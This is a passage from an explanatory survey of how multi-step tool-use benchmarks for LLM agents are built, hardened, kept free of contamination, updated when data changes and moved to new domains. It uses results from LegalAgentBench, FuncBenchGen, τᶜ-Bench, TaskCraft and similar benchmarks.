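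GLM-4's rise from 0.18 at three hops to 0.37 at four is about two standard errors. One or two rises of that size are likely by chance among so many comparisons, but seven other combinations also did better at four hops than at three. This may be because paths of different depths overlap little, so the three-hop paths could run through more awkward tables.

The agent's method affected scores more than path length did. On the same three-hop tasks, GPT-4o scored 0.75 with ReAct and 0.28 with Plan-and-Solve, a larger gap than the one between one-hop and five-hop tasks with ReAct. A Plan-and-Solve agent plans everything in advance, so it has to guess what each call will return.

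The ten-step limit also makes long tasks harder, although an agent that reaches it can still answer from what it has found. After the necessary calls and a final step to finish, an agent has about eight spare steps on a one-hop task and four on a five-hop task.

### Multiplying the chances of each step

The simplest model of path length assumes that every hop succeeds with the same probability p, that the hops are independent, and that the agent can't recover from a mistake. The chance of completing n hops is then

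P(n) = pⁿ

With p = 0.91, this gives 0.91, 0.83, 0.75, 0.69 and 0.62 for one to five hops. GPT-4o's results with ReAct are within five points of each of these.

The model fits GPT-4o mini's scores badly. GPT-4o mini did slightly better than GPT-4o on one-hop tasks, and its score of 0.933 there predicts 0.71 at five hops, but it scored 0.26. One-hop tasks leave out much of what makes a chain difficult, such as realizing that the question requires an unstated lookup and copying the result into the next call. A designer therefore can't use p measured on one-hop tasks to predict scores on longer ones.

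Even a good fit to pⁿ needs careful interpretation, because pⁿ is the chance of finishing a task, while LegalAgentBench also gives partial credit. The five-hop tasks have nearly twice as many answer keywords as the three-hop tasks, so an agent can more easily earn partial credit on them.

Agents can also recover from mistakes. Suppose each call succeeds 80% of the time, and the agent notices half of its failures and retries those calls once. Its chance of completing a step rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.88, and its chance of completing five steps rises from 33% to 53%.

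Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty, which makes the average score fall more slowly than pⁿ. If p is 1 for half of the tasks and 0.8 for the rest, the average p is 0.9. For five steps, the formula would give 0.9⁵ = 0.59, but the true average is (1 + 0.8⁵) / 2 = 0.66.

Results from τᶜ-Bench, which Keren and colleagues generated from tool sequences, show how large such differences can be. Gemini 3 Flash passed 34% of its attempts at the airline tasks. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have passed all three attempts on about 4% of them (0.34³), but it did so on 22%.

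### What the number of hops leaves out

A task's hops are the steps in its planning tree, but an agent may need more calls than hops. Suppose a LegalAgentBench question asked which of the law firms in a company's lawsuits has the most registered capital. The path has three steps: list the lawsuits, look up the law firms, and sort the amounts. If the lawsuits involve eight firms, the agent needs ten calls, which uses up the step limit. If each call has a 95% chance of success, the agent would succeed 86% of the time on three calls and 60% on ten.

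A single hop can also be hard when the question could refer to more than one field. LegalAgentBench's table of closed enforcement cases has one column for the amount a court set out to collect and another for the amount still unpaid, so "the amount in the case" could mean either. Li and colleagues report that models often confused the date when a case was filed with the date of its trial. Adding hops doesn't test whether a model can tell such fields apart.

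Shortcuts make a task look harder than it is. An agent that already knows the district in the Beijing question, or that has only one amount to add up, can skip a call, but the task still counts as long in the results.

If enough tasks have shortcuts, the scores by length become misleading. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of steps, and half of the five-hop tasks have a two-hop shortcut that it always finds. It scores 0.81 on those tasks and 0.59 on the others, for an average of 0.70. That is between its expected scores for three hops (0.73) and four (0.66). A reader would conclude that the agent handles long chains well, although it took only two hops on half of the tasks.

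Comparing successful runs with the reference path can reveal some shortcuts. On the τᶜ-Bench shop tasks, the shortest successful runs average 9.2 calls, compared with 10.7 in the reference sequences. The 9.2 average counts each unsolved task at its full reference length. Agents could therefore pass at least some tasks without making all the reference calls.

### Controlled tests with invented functions

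With real tools, a longer path usually changes several things about the task at once. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by inventing the tools. Its generator, FuncBenchGen, creates a tool graph of functions with meaningless names, such as "func_yep", that return three-digit numbers. The agent sees the function descriptions and some starting values, but not the graph, and has to find the value of one target variable.

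A function returns the right number only for exactly the right inputs. Otherwise, it returns a random wrong number, with no error message to alert the agent.

The generator can change the depth of a task, which is the number of links in its longest chain, without changing the number of functions. Here are three ways to arrange five functions when E computes the target:

```
depth 1    A, B, C and D → E
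depth 2    A → B → E,  and C and D → E
depth 4    A → B → C → D → E
```

All three need five calls. The last has the same shape as a five-hop task in LegalAgentBench.

Maekawa and colleagues tested seven models from 2025 and allowed each at most twice the minimum number of calls. These are the success rates for four of the models, averaged over all depths and numbers of irrelevant functions:

| Model | 5 functions | 10 functions | 20 functions |
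|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.5% | 14.4% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.5% | 13.8% | 7.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 2.2% | 0.2% |

More required calls clearly made these tasks harder. Under the independent-steps model, doubling the number of calls should square the success rate. This prediction is almost exactly right for GPT-5 from 10 to 20 functions (0.382² = 0.146), but it is too high from 5 to 10, where it gives 53% and GPT-5 scored 38.2%. The two Gemini models scored well above the prediction at 20 functions, as one would expect from an average over easy and hard graphs.

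Gemini 2.5 Flash usually failed by stopping almost at once, not by losing track of a long chain. When it failed a 20-function task, it had made only 1.3 calls on average.

The number of calls only partly explains a task's difficulty, because depth also matters. With ten functions in every task, GPT-5 solved nearly 90% at depth 1 and generally fewer than 30% from depth 4 to depth 8. The decline was not steady, as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 did slightly better at depths 8 and 9 than at depths 5 to 7.

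At depth 9 the ten functions form a single chain, and each call needs only the result of the one before. At middle depths, some functions need results from several branches, and the agent has to work out which ones. LegalAgentBench's multi-hop questions all come from single chains, so they leave out the arrangement that seems hardest.

Functions that the solution doesn't need also affect the score. FuncBenchGen calls such a function connected if it can take the output of a necessary one, and disconnected if it can't. Connected functions lowered scores the most for nearly all the models. Disconnected ones had mixed effects, and GPT-5 did better with them than with no extra functions. LegalAgentBench has many connected distractors. Nine of its tools accept a company's name, so when a path needs one of them, the agent could call any of the other eight by mistake.

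Maekawa and colleagues also classified every faulty call. For GPT-5, 80% of them used a variable whose value the agent had not yet found, and the other 20% used a wrong value. The models almost never called a function that didn't exist or gave a function the wrong number of inputs.

They then changed the functions so that each one returned its own result plus a list of all the values found so far. This gave the agent no new information, but it raised GPT-5's success rate from 62.5% to 81.3% on tasks with five functions and connected distractors. The paths were the same, so much of the difficulty had come from keeping track of values.

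These tasks are harder than most real ones, because real tools usually have informative names and often return an error when an input is wrong. The comparisons between graph shapes are therefore more useful than the success rates, which also come from models that OpenAI and Google have since replaced.

### More faults in one task

τ²-Bench's telecom tasks become longer in a different way, because each combines two to nine faults that the agent has to get fixed. Barres and colleagues found that the scores of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, two models from spring 2025, fell as the number of faults or necessary actions increased. On tasks with more than seven actions, they were close to zero.

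Some of the difficulty came from guiding a customer. When Barres and colleagues removed the customer and let the agent operate the phone itself, the overall score rose by 18 points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini. The gain was 30 to 40 points on short tasks but less than 20 on long ones, so long tasks were hard even without a customer.

The number of faults is not a clean measure of length, because it varies with the kind of complaint:

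| Faults | No service | No mobile data | No picture messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 18 tasks | 16 | 17 |
| 4–5 | 11 | 12 | 11 |
| 6–7 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| 8–9 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

All ten of the longest tasks are about picture messages. Barres and colleagues designed complaints about picture messages and mobile data to be the hardest, and fixing either can first require restoring the phone's basic service. An agent may therefore repair one fault correctly and see no improvement because another is still present. Tasks with eight faults might be harder than tasks with three partly because they involve a harder type of complaint.

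The customer's character also mattered. Agents did better when the customer was a patient office administrator than when the customer was a retired librarian who gets flustered by technical terms, although the same generator produced the faults in both cases.

### Harder tasks with the same path

Keren and colleagues compared the longest and shortest tasks generated by TASTE, the method behind τᶜ-Bench, and left out those of middling length. Agents scored 13 to 20 points lower on the long tasks in all three domains. In the airline and shop domains, agents also scored 16 to 31 points lower on tasks in which many of the calls change the database than on tasks that mostly read from it.

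The second result partly reflects the scoring, which checks only the final database. A wrong change always counts against the agent, but a skipped lookup counts only if it leads to a mistake. A designer who wants to control difficulty should therefore count calls that change the database separately from lookups.

Keren and colleagues made most of their tasks harder without altering the path. After generating a plain version of each task, they used three LLM calls to rewrite it:

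1. The model looks at each call that changes the database and picks ways to mislead the agent from a catalogue that people wrote. The customer might give wrong details, demand something the policy forbids, or hold back information.
2. It adds decoy records to the database, such as a fully booked flight on the route the customer wants.
3. It rewrites the customer's instructions to use these tricks, keeping the correct calls and their inputs the same.

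One airline task has a plain version and a harder version, both with the same ten reference calls. In both, a passenger wants to move a delayed flight to New York. In the plain version, he gives his booking number and pays with the card on file. In the harder version, he makes the agent find the booking, and his profile also has one to Newark. He also insists on paying with a card that isn't in his profile, claims a higher membership level than he has, and asks for $150 in compensation instead of $50.

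The verifier agent then tries the new version with hints. If the agent keeps failing, the program tries a milder rewrite, and if that fails too, the program keeps the plain task.

For two agents on the airline and shop tasks, success rates were 36–55% lower on the versions that Gemini 3 Pro rewrote than on the plain ones. Rewrites by GPT-5.2 lowered them by only 16–37%, so Keren and colleagues used Gemini. This comparison is the clearest evidence that a task's difficulty can change a lot while its path stays the same. However, picking the model that lowers scores most also favours unfair rewrites, which the verifier has to catch.

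The next table shows the scores on the corrected τ²-Bench tasks and on τᶜ-Bench, with Gemini 3 Flash playing the customer.

| Agent | Airline | Shop | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72 → 0.64 | 0.67 → 0.54 | 0.81 → 0.72 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.57 → 0.49 | 0.92 → 0.59 | 0.55 → 0.44 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 → 0.34 | 0.88 → 0.44 | 0.90 → 0.55 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.49 → 0.41 | 0.47 → 0.47 | 0.53 → 0.48 |
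| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.58 → 0.21 | 0.79 → 0.36 | 0.35 → 0.27 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.50 → 0.13 | 0.48 → 0.27 | 0.40 → 0.38 |

Counting the runs with GPT-5.2 as the customer, the score fell in 31 of 33 comparisons, stayed the same in one and rose in one. The size of the drop varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash tied on the original airline tasks, but Claude was 30 points ahead on the new ones.

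The model playing the simulated customer affected scores about as much as path length did. On the new airline tasks, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.34 when Gemini played the customer and 0.56 when GPT-5.2 did. GPT-5.2 scored 0.49 with the Gemini customer and 0.34 with the GPT-5.2 customer.

Keren and colleagues also applied TASTE to AppWorld, which has no simulated customer, and the results help separate the effect of new tool sequences from that of the hardening. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.5% on a sample of the original tasks, 86% on the plain new tasks and 56% on the hardened ones. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75%, 84% and 50% on the same three sets. In this test, nearly all the added difficulty came from the hardening, although each figure is from one run on 24 or 50 tasks.

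The strongest of these models came out between December 2025 and February 2026, and their developers have since released better ones. Extra hops may lower scores less for GPT-5.5, a somewhat newer model. In the VAKRA results by Naik and colleagues, it scored 70% on single calls and 60% on chained database lookups, though the two sets contain different questions.

### Extending a task that already works

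A designer can lengthen a short task with a known answer instead of choosing a long path at the start. *TaskCraft* (Shi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does this in two ways, mainly to produce training data for agents that search the web and read documents.

Depth-based extension replaces a name in the question with a description that the agent has to look up. One example starts by asking who directed *Interstellar*. A search agent finds a broader category that the film belongs to, and an LLM writes a second question that asks for a science fiction film released on November 7, 2014, with *Interstellar* as the answer. The program merges the two questions into one that asks who directed the science fiction film released on that date. The answer is still Christopher Nolan, but the agent needs one more step to find it. Repeating the process adds more steps to the start of the chain.

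The main advantage is that only the new link needs checking. An LLM checks that the description is logically sound and that the merged question uses it in place of the name. Another LLM then tries to answer the merged question, and the program discards the question if its answer is too easy to infer.

The new link must also identify only one thing, and the example shows how easily it can fail to do so. Disney's *Big Hero 6*, an animated film about a boy and his robot, opened in American cinemas on the same day as *Interstellar*'s wide release, so the number of correct answers depends on whether *Big Hero 6* counts as science fiction.

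Such errors accumulate with each extension. When people checked 48 extended tasks, they judged 82.3% of the extensions valid. If that rate held for every extension and the errors were independent, about 46% of tasks with four extensions would have no invalid extensions (0.823⁴). Low scores on the longest tasks would then partly reflect faulty questions.

Width-based extension merges two questions into one. In one example, the first question asks for Apple's earnings per share in the first quarter of 2025 and the second asks for its price-earnings ratio in the same period. Merging them doubles the work without making either part depend on the other.

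How a longer path affects the score depends on the scoring rule. If an agent answers each of two parts correctly 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets both right 64% of the time. Under LegalAgentBench's partial credit, it would still average 80%, so the longer task would look no harder.

The source of the information had a large effect on difficulty in *TaskCraft*. On a sample of 1,000 generated tasks, the agent Smolagents answered 51% of those based on web pages and 54% of those based on PDF text, but only 22% of those that required reading an image.

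Guo, Zhou and colleagues argue in *Towards Self-Evolving Agent Benchmarks* (2025) that making a task bigger often just makes it repetitive. Booking three flights instead of one takes longer but requires the same planning. Their system, TRACE, has an agent explore variations on an existing task, then write the new question based on what it found and did.

One starting question asks for the volume of a fish-carrying bag in a student paper about feeding a dragon. The new question asks how much fish someone could carry in cylindrical containers made from five square metres of metal, given a weight limit for each container. The agent still has to find the paper, but it also has to use calculus to find the best shape for the containers. The path is longer, but most of the added difficulty comes from needing calculus, a different skill from finding the paper.

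TRACE reruns each step of the recorded solution and checks its logic. It also gives the new question to a separate agent that has the same tools but hasn't seen the solution. If that agent answers it reliably, TRACE rejects the task or sends it back for more changes.

Guo and colleagues used TRACE on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants with three difficulty levels. After two rounds, GPT-5 Mini's score on tasks that began at the easiest level fell from 57% to 16%. On tasks that began at the hardest level, it rose from 19% to 38%. The second-round scores at that level are all multiples of one-eighth, which suggests only eight tasks, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

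Rejecting the tasks that an agent can solve raises the share of faulty tasks, because the agent usually can't solve those. Suppose 10% of the new tasks are faulty, and the separate agent solves 60% of the sound tasks but none of the faulty ones. After every solved task is rejected, the sound tasks left amount to 36% of the original pool and the faulty ones to 10%, so the share of faulty tasks rises from 10% to 22%. TRACE's rerun of the solution should remove many faulty tasks beforehand, but it can't detect a question that allows a second answer.

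## Keeping tasks fresh and moving to new data

A task's difficulty can also change after its release, even if its path stays the same. New models may learn the answer in training, or the underlying data may change and make the stored answer wrong. Generated benchmarks are easier to update because a program can make new tasks, but some kinds of replacement take much more work than others.

### Leaked questions and known facts

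Contamination means that a model's training data included a benchmark's contents. The data may have included the questions and answers themselves, for example from a public copy of the benchmark, or only the facts behind the questions.

When Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on FreebaseQA, it answered 90% of the trivia questions without the knowledge graph. The model may have memorized the questions or already known the facts. New questions about the same facts would help repair the set only if the model had memorized the old ones.

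A model can also answer part of a chain without tools. Cattaneo and colleagues ask who wrote the lyrics to the national anthem of the country that is home to the Nauru reed warbler. The three hops go from the bird to Nauru, then to its anthem, then to the lyricist, Margaret Hendrie. Without tools, GPT-5 Mini named the right country and anthem but the wrong lyricist. It got no credit, but with tools it would need only one lookup to complete the three-hop task.

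Agents that search the web can also find leaked answers during the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, ran Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions. The agent found both the question and its answer online for 507 of 2,089 questions (24%) in MedMCQA, one of the older sets, and for 23 of 2,450 (1%) in MedXpertQA, a newer set.

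Leaks raised scores by an estimated 4% at most. The effect is small partly because the agent could already answer most of the MedMCQA questions. LegalAgentBench avoids such leaks as long as agents have only its 37 tools, but its tasks are public, so they could still end up in a model's training data.

### Closed-book tests

A closed-book test, in which a model answers the questions without tools, can reveal contamination at either level. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark for agents' memory, uses one as a filter. Three models tried each of 1,604 candidate questions, with the option to decline, and the filter flagged any question that at least two answered correctly. The final set has 1,414 questions, so the filter removed at most 12%.

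Requiring two correct answers reduces the effect of lucky guesses, but three models guessing at random on a question with four options would still produce at least two correct answers 16% of the time. The filter also leaves mostly questions that these three models failed, so their closed-book scores on the final set are too low to serve as a baseline, as *RECON* acknowledges.

A newer model may know answers that these three did not. Designers could repeat the filter for each new model, but the set of questions would change every time, and older scores would no longer be comparable.

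*AgentHop* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step questions about scientific papers, instead keeps its questions and reports the difference between each model's scores with and without tools. Models choose from four options in both cases. Those that did worse without tools generally gained more from having them. This is partly because a model that already scores 80% can gain at most 20 points. Dividing the gain by the largest possible gain makes the comparison fairer. By that measure, a model that goes from 30% to 65% and one that goes from 80% to 90% have both gained half of what they could.

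Cattaneo and colleagues show how much the choice of questions matters. They tested GPT-5 Mini alone and with SubgraphRAG, a program that retrieves relevant facts from Wikidata. They used two question sets, Mintaka, which people wrote, and GTSQA, which they generated themselves.

| Questions | GPT-5 Mini alone | With retrieved facts | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | 79% | 86% | 34% |
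| GTSQA | 31% | 78% | 68% |

Mintaka is a poor test of retrieval because the model can answer most of its questions from memory. GTSQA is a better test, though matching answers to the stored text undercounts what models can answer from memory. Without tools, GPT-4.1 scored 34% on GTSQA with text matching and 39% when another LLM judged its answers.

### Data that models can't know

Designers can also invent the data. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) built three fictional databases modelled on a Tencent video game, music service and meeting planner. An LLM filled in the tables in order of dependence, so every album belonged to an existing artist and every song to an existing album. The database rejected any row that pointed to a missing record.

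Claude Opus 4.7 explored each database with SQL and code, changed a copy of it, and wrote a request that would produce the same change if carried out. The agents under test get only ordinary product tools, such as ones for searching for songs or booking a room. The benchmark has 323 tasks, and the same database can supply many because the generator can pick different records and conditions each time.

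A model can't have learned from training which songs an invented user has saved, though it may have learned how music apps usually work. Zheng and colleagues also keep the databases and tasks private so that developers can't train on them. But this prevents outsiders from looking for faults. Outside researchers found dozens in τ-Bench because its tasks were public.

Maekawa and colleagues avoid leaks without keeping their test secret, because a program creates its functions and values when the test begins. This makes the tasks less realistic, since real functions don't have names like "func_yep". A developer could still train a model on other tasks from the same public generator, which would give it practice at this kind of puzzle without showing it any of the test's answers.

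Another option is to ask about facts that are newer than the models. The program behind *LiveSearchBench* (2025) compares two copies of Wikidata and keeps the statements that are new or changed in the later copy. It turns them into questions with a single answer, such as which country will host the ICLR 2026 conference (Brazil). One batch of 300 questions uses changes between May and August 2025. For comparison, another 300 use changes between September and December 2021, which the tested models probably saw in training. These are the average scores for Qwen2.5-14B, the largest of the four small models in the main results:

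| | 2021 facts | 2025 facts |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 21% | 7% |
| Best search method | 55% | 28% |

The newer facts were harder to find as well as to remember, probably because few pages mention new and obscure entities. So a low score on fresh questions partly reflects the search engine. The two batches may also differ in difficulty by chance.

A statement that is new to Wikidata can also describe an old fact. For example, an editor might add a 19th-century painter's birthplace in June 2025. An example question in *LiveSearchBench* asks which footballer has played for Real Madrid, Juventus and Al Nassr, and Cristiano Ronaldo has fit that description since early 2023. Questions also become less fresh over time, since the training data of a model trained in 2026 may cover everything in the August 2025 batch.

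The simplest way to refresh LegalAgentBench is to put new entities into its existing paths. Li and colleagues keep two entities for each path, and a program could replace them with others that pass the entity check. At most 43 companies can complete the spending-restriction path, so it allows at most 21 separate pairs, including the original.

New entities make memorized answers useless, but a model trained on the old questions may already have learned which tools to call. The new tasks may also be easier, for example if the new company has only one restriction case.

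### When the database changes

A change in the database can make a stored answer wrong without causing any error. Suppose a court lifts the smallest of the four restrictions in the LegalAgentBench example. The tools still work, and an agent that uses them correctly now gets 3,528,349 yuan. The stored answer is still 3,546,224 yuan, so the benchmark marks the agent wrong, and the results look the same as if the agent had made a mistake.

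Longer paths are more likely to go out of date because they depend on more facts. If each fact has a 1% chance of changing in any month, then after a year a change would affect 11% of tasks that depend on one fact, 30% of those that depend on three, and 45% of those that depend on five. Even a perfect agent would then appear to do worse on longer tasks.

Designers can freeze the database so that the tools' results always match the stored answers. But the frozen copy gradually becomes outdated, and a model trained on more recent data may answer from that training instead of the tool's output.

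The alternative is to update the data and rerun the stored queries. Cattaneo and colleagues did this when they checked GTSQA's 2015 facts against a copy of Wikidata from 20 July 2025. For each question, one query returned every current answer, and a second returned the facts supporting them. For later updates, they suggest either dropping outdated questions again or replacing the old facts with current ones. Neither requires an LLM to work out the answers again.

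The agent has to search the same copy of the data that supplied the answers, so GTSQA stores answers for both its 2015 and 2025 copies. If it stored only the 2025 answers, a system that searched the 2015 extract for the director of the film based on *The Vicomte of Bragelonne* could lose credit for missing a second director, who is a valid answer only in the 2025 copy.

Rerunning the queries leaves several problems:

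- The wording stays the same, so a question about "the director" fits badly once there are two.
- If a query returns nothing, the question has lost its premise and has to go.
- New facts can make a clue unnecessary, so the program has to test again whether each question is minimal.
- If editors start recording a fact under a different relation, the old query may miss it.

Scores from before and after an update also come from different tests. *LiveSearchBench* records a digital fingerprint and a date for each copy of Wikidata, so researchers can tell which version a score is based on.

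In LegalAgentBench, the stored solution path can be used like a query. A program can rerun its calls and replace the answer and the scoring keywords. This works less well for the defence statements, where a change in the law may require a different argument.

Benchmarks that draw their answers from ordinary text have no query to rerun. *HoH* (2025) updates its questions every month from new copies of Wikipedia. LLMs write and review the new answers, so each update can add mistakes, whereas a correct query gives the right answer whenever the database is right.

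### The cost of new tasks

Keren and colleagues' method, TASTE, cost $725 in model calls for the 278 tasks of τᶜ-Bench, or about $2.60 per task including the sampling. Testing 11 combinations of agent and simulated customer cost another $520. Neither figure includes the researchers' time. Keren and colleagues also reused τ²-Bench's databases, tools and company policies, which a designer without them would have to build first.

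Generating single questions with stored queries takes less model computation. Cattaneo and colleagues used 2,500–6,500 input tokens per candidate question and kept 10–25% of the candidates, so each accepted question took roughly 10,000–65,000 input tokens. Rewording it took another 200–250, and running the queries took almost no compute.

Human review is the larger expense. Li and colleagues had people check all 300 LegalAgentBench tasks. If two reviewers each spent 20 minutes on a task at $25 an hour, the review would cost about $17 per task, or $5,000 in total. The per-task cost would be more than six times TASTE's, and higher still with legal experts, who would charge more.

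A benchmark that regularly replaces its questions needs human review each time. *LiveSearchBench* has an automatic pipeline, but five PhD researchers still reviewed all 600 questions in its two batches. Rerunning a stored path on updated data takes less review work because reviewers have already approved the question and can concentrate on answers that changed.

### Moving to another database

Cattaneo and colleagues tried their system, SynthKGQA, on Hetionet, a biomedical knowledge graph with about 45,000 entities, such as genes, diseases and drugs, and 24 kinds of relation. They generated 1,000 questions, and again 10–25% of the candidates passed the query check. GPT-4o-mini failed to answer 1.17% of the accepted questions from the supplied facts, compared with 0.49% for GTSQA. If the 1,000 were candidates rather than accepted questions, 1.17% is only about two questions, so the difference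 means little.

Most of the process carried over because Hetionet stores its facts in the same form as Wikidata. The published prompt names Wikidata and uses its identifiers in the examples, so at least those parts need to be replaced to use another graph.

The trial had no human audit like the one for GTSQA, and an error in one of the published examples shows why it needs one. In the source data, a gene is involved in binding to a "repressing transcription factor", a protein that reduces the activity of other genes, but the reworded question describes the "repression of the transcription factor binding", which reverses the meaning. The question still passed the automatic checks. A reviewer would need some knowledge of biology to notice the error, so moving to a specialist subject makes review harder even when the program needs few changes.

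Keren and colleagues had to do more new work to move TASTE to AppWorld, where agents write programs instead of talking to a customer:

| Step | What happened in AppWorld |
|---|---|
| Sampling tool sequences | Carried over, using calls from 147 existing programs |
| Grouping sequences and picking one per group | Carried over |
| Writing tasks | Redone, with GPT-5.4 writing 50 tasks, each with a working reference program |
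| Hardening | Redone for tasks without a conversation |
| Scoring | Redone using AppWorld's own framework |

The four agents tested scored 28.6–40.5% lower on the hardened tasks than on the plain ones. The plain new tasks worked but did not separate the agents, which all scored between 84% and 86%. On a sample of AppWorld's original tasks, the same agents scored between 42% and 88%. DeepSeek 3.1, the weakest on the original tasks, doubled its score on the plain new ones.

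Hardening the tasks lowered the scores to between 50% and 60%, a spread that could easily be due to chance. Keren and colleagues also hardened the tasks against Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which may put those two models at a disadvantage.

Both moves were to settings where much of the work had already been done. AppWorld even came with working apps, example programs and a scoring system. The three databases by Zheng and colleagues are better evidence that starting from scratch can work, since they generated the data for each and built and tested its tools. But they could design those databases to be complete and consistent, which hospital and court records rarely are.

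LegalAgentBench's rules for selecting paths and its loop for checking entities could stay the same if the benchmark moved to another field. Designers would need new tools and trees, reviewers who know the field, and a replacement for the rewriting rule that connects each question to a legal need.
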